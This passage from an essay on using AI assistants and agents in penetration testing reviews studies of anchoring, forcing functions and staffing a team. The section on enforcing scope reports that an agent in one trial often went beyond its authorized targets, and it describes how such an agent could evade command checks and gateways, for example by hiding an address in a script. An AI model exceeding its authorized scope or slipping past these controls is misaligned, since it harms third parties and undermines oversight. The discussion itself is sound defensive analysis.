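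*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested measures of this kind, called *cognitive forcing functions*, on 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some sessions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they saw the suggestion only after either giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

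| Condition | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing function | 27% | 57% |

The forcing functions undid almost half of the damage from wrong suggestions but did not significantly change overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, people became less accurate when the AI was right, falling from about 72% to 67%. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so having people answer first had no clear advantage over a short wait. People also found the system more complex with a forcing function. Those who most liked or trusted the system tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so popularity is a poor basis for choosing a team's procedure.

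Professionals show a similar trade-off. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays, each for 33 possible findings. Eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing an AI's assessment, and 11 saw it from the start. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 65% of the time and the second group 71%.

The radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI, although it was more accurate than either group of radiologists. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but those who committed first considered the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others.

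*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customized GPT-4 before or after making their own diagnosis. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it second and 85% when they consulted it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher. They also took 631 seconds per case, compared with 723 for physicians who followed the instructions to answer first.

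The break-even formula suggests why the results are mixed. If committing first halves the rates at which people adopt right and wrong advice, the ratio between the two rates stays the same, but the advice has half the effect. This reduces the harm to an expert whom the model would mislead, but also the benefit to one who could learn from a better model. Committing first is a sensible precaution when the tester is better than the model at the decision, such as judging what a familiar client would have left exposed.

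Delaying access to the model works best when people have enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time wrote the best essays when they got access to a model late, but people under time pressure did best with access from the start. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI's advice about as much weight as their own first assessment, and more when they were short of time. A rushed tester may therefore benefit most from early help but also be most likely to rely on it too much.

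In a week-long penetration test, Ruth could take 20 minutes after her first scan to write down her most promising ways in and what would make her abandon each one. The stopping conditions matter most, because her own note that the mail gateway looks vulnerable could anchor her just as a model's suggestion could. A condition such as "stop if two different exploits fail" gives her a reason to move on.

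The tester should then keep her list from the model until it has made its own. Everett and colleagues found that the model anchored on physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of cases, all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. A tester who first tells the model that she suspects the mail gateway may likewise get her own hunch back and mistake it for a second opinion.

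### Evidence instead of verdicts

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's wording affects security decisions in two tasks. In the first, 34 people with varied backgrounds judged whether emails were phishing, with help from Llama 2 7B. In the second, 24 people who knew computer science but were not professional analysts looked for intrusions in network traffic records, with help from GPT-4. Each person also judged some cases without help.

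AI help improved results on both tasks. People caught 75% of intrusions with it and 59% without it. But in the phishing task, they were much more likely to follow a definite answer, such as "This is a phishing email", than a tentative one (the reported coefficient of 1.57 implies nearly five times the odds). The wording was not randomized, so the model may have sounded more certain about easy emails, on which people would have agreed with it anyway.

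| What people did | Phishing cases | Intrusion cases |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 14 | 14 |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 8 | 6 |

A model that always sounds cautious is a poor solution. Tariq and colleagues observed that people in their study ignored good advice more often than bad advice misled them, and sometimes ignored correct answers because those answers sounded unsure. How certain the model sounds should match how often it is right. Until it does, a tester can ask the model for the observations behind a lead and disregard its tone.

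*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) explores a version of this called *evaluative AI*, in which the system offers evidence about the possible answers and the person decides among them. The approach is partly a response to experts' tendency to underuse even accurate advice after committing to an answer. Court staff face a similar choice when they check whether a creditor's documents justify a judgment. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that linked its answers to passages in the documents raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by about a quarter. The study compared this assistant with no assistant, so the gains may have come from the answers rather than the links.

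There is less evidence that asking people questions about a model's plan helps. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. People asked to identify a plan's hidden assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people asked to imagine changing one of its steps, but neither group differed significantly from people asked no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the people asked about assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those asked no questions. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, also cites findings that cognitive forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

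Red teamers can usually test a claim, which is a better option than more questions. Ruth could have asked the model for the quickest safe test that could prove its lead wrong. For the mail gateway, she would have checked whether the flaw still existed instead of trusting the version number, and that might have saved her most of a day.

### Ten testers, three ways to staff a team

The simplest protection against homogenization is to have some testers work without the model, but those testers then lose the gains from using it. Suppose a network has 20 flaws of familiar kinds, which the model tends to look for, and 10 unusual flaws. In an easy version of the network, an unaided tester has a 20% chance of finding each flaw. An assisted tester has a 40% chance of finding each familiar flaw but only a 5% chance of finding each unusual one. In a hard version, all these chances are a quarter as large.

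Suppose also that all ten testers have equal skill and time, search the whole network independently and report nothing false. The split team has five assisted and five unaided testers. The table shows the average number of flaws each team finds.

| Team | Easy network: familiar | Easy network: unusual | Easy network: total | Hard network: familiar | Hard network: unusual | Hard network: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
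| None assisted | 17.9 | 8.9 | 26.8 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| All assisted | 19.9 | 4.0 | 23.9 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 14.2 |
| Split | 19.5 | 7.5 | 27.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 13.6 |

In the easy network, each assisted tester finds more flaws than each unaided one (8.5 compared with 6), but a fully assisted team finds the fewest in total. Ten people find nearly all the familiar flaws without help, so the model mainly draws them away from the unusual ones. In the hard network, even ten assisted testers miss many familiar flaws, and a fully assisted team finds the most in total.

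The trial by Yu and colleagues looks more like the hard network. An average unaided tester made about 4% of the 128 known findings, and the assisted group as a whole made far more distinct findings than the unaided group. A client with a similar network and a small team should probably give everyone the model. Splitting the team makes more sense when the team is large, the target is small or other testers have already searched the system.

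In the hard network, the split team is better if an unusual flaw is worth at least 1.4 times as much as a familiar one. An unusual flaw might be worth more because an attacker is likely to try routes that ordinary testing misses.

A split team also limits the loss if assisted testers duplicate one another's work. The table assumes that assisted testers search independently. If they all followed the same suggestions in the easy network and found exactly the same flaws, a fully assisted team would find only 8.5 flaws on average, while the split team would still find 23.

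### Other ways to keep a team varied

Asking half the team to work without AI may be difficult, since many programmers refused to do so in METR's later study. A manager could instead have everyone work unaided at first and introduce the model afterwards. A little evidence suggests that this preserves variety. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with each other less than those who saw it immediately (0.49 versus 0.55, on a measure that corrects for chance).

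Giving testers different parts of the network would also spread them out, and giving them different models might help a little, but neither removes shared blind spots. When the target is a chatbot, changing persona prompts is an easy way to vary the attacks.

Rewards for originality had mixed results in Jo and Raghavan's writing experiments, and in red teaming they could backfire. Suppose a team divides the points for each flaw among everyone who finds it. If eight people find a serious flaw worth 8 points, each gets 1 point, while a person who alone finds a minor flaw worth 2 points gets 2. Testers would have a reason to skip the serious flaw and to hide promising leads from colleagues. A safer scheme would give full points to everyone who finds a serious flaw, plus a bonus if nobody else finds it.

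### Keeping the expert's understanding

The experiment by Basque and colleagues suggests a division of labour for reverse engineering. An analyst could let the model identify the encryption and compression code, ask it for summaries early, and then work on their own to name the program's custom functions and form hypotheses about them. The pooled studies are also tentative evidence for dividing the work.

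In a penetration test, the model could sort scan results, adapt known exploits and draft the description of a flaw that Ruth has already demonstrated. Ruth would decide what the results meant, which lead to pursue and whether the evidence justified a finding. This division should follow evidence of which tasks the model does well rather than tradition. If an agent becomes better at choosing leads than at writing reports, the tester should focus on the reports.

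Some friction may also help people understand work they have delegated. Panetta's *A framework to stop A.I. from rotting your brain* describes a programming experiment by Sreecharan Sankaranarayanan in which some participants had to answer questions about their AI-assisted project partway through. When participants later had to fix problems in the code without AI, 39% of those who had answered questions failed, compared with 77% of those who had not. A red team could ask the tester to explain an attack route to a colleague before the agent continues along it.

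Regular unaided practice is a reasonable precaution against deskilling, even if the risk is uncertain, because it sacrifices few points. At the average scores in the trial by Yu and colleagues, a tester who works without the agent one day in twenty would score about 3% fewer points overall. On that day, the tester should work through a whole unfamiliar target, because diagnosis and planning skills may fade before the ability to type commands does. If the team records the scores from these days, it can also see whether its members' unaided performance is falling.

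### Linking claims to evidence and enforcing scope

Yu and colleagues recommend that tools link each claim in a report to the actions and evidence behind it, so that the report is easier to check. For the freight company's database flaw, the link would lead to the portal's address, the exact text Ruth entered, the database's reply and the time. Software could then check whether the machine named in the report matches the one in the evidence, which would have caught the report that attributed stolen passwords to the wrong machine.

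Linking a finding to evidence doesn't guarantee that the evidence is sufficient. Someone still has to notice, for example, that a suspicious response from a password-reset page does not prove an account takeover. Having a colleague repeat the attack from the written steps is a stronger check, and a team with little time could reserve it for serious findings.

Red teams need more than written instructions to keep an agent within scope. One practitioner surveyed by Yu and colleagues explained that an agent may lose track of its limits when software compresses the record of a long session. It may also fail to follow limits that are still in the record. The researchers therefore recommend checking each of the agent's actions against a list of authorized targets and sending its traffic through a gateway that blocks connections to any other target.

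Neither control catches everything. Once Ruth controls the freight company's web server, an agent can run a scan from there. A gateway on her side would detect only the connection to the web server, not the server's scan of the payroll network. Software that checks commands could catch the scan, unless the agent had hidden the address inside a script. The company could block the route to payroll during the test, but it must not hide from Ruth that the route normally exists. Using both controls is worth the trouble on a network where a mistake could harm outsiders.

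### When the model is better than the expert

Many of these measures protect the expert's role, which could be a mistake, because a client who pays for a security test has no reason to prefer flaws found by a person. If an agent alone finds more flaws than the expert, then making the expert commit first, name every function or work unaided may leave more flaws in the system than it uncovers. In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, the strongest agents analysed the programs as well as the ten best people did, in a fraction of the time.

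A better model could quickly change the advice in the staffing example. In the easy network, the split team finds more flaws because assisted testers find each unusual flaw only 5% of the time. If a better model raised that figure to about 16%, assisting everyone would find as many flaws as splitting the team, even though unaided testers would still be better at finding the unusual ones. Above that rate, the team would find fewer flaws if five people worked without the model.

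But this is an argument against restricting the model, and it doesn't rule out all human work. A physician and an AI must settle on one diagnosis, and the physicians in the study by Everett and colleagues scored no higher with AI than the AI did alone. A red team can instead run the agent by itself, have people test the same system without it, and give the client every verified finding from both. The combined list can't be shorter than either list, and neither side can anchor the other.

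Results from the trial by Yu and colleagues suggest that one unaided tester plus the agent's solo run would have produced at least 22 findings, compared with an average of 15.3 for one assisted tester. The extra run would have added little to the cost. However, that pair would have been much less likely than an assisted tester to reach the internal network, and the comparison relies on a single run of the agent.

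Having testers and the agent work separately looks less attractive for a larger group. The 20 unaided testers and the agent together made between 70 and 84 distinct findings, depending on how much the agent's findings overlapped with the testers'. The 20 assisted testers made 104. Twenty separate runs of the agent might have closed the gap, but nobody tested this.

Running the agent and an unassisted human team separately is better when the client wants a broad list of flaws, the agent does at least as well alone as with a person, and the people are likely to find flaws it misses. This design also requires technical limits on the agent's scope, because the agent in the trial often went out of scope when it worked alone. Assistance is better when success depends on a long chain of steps where the agent tends to get stuck, or when the client lacks the resources to check two sets of findings.

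A team with a week could use both designs. The people and the agent would work separately until Thursday, then exchange notes. With a record of each side's own ideas, Ruth could more easily see which parts of the network were unexplored, and she could spend Friday directing the agent at whatever neither of them had tried.
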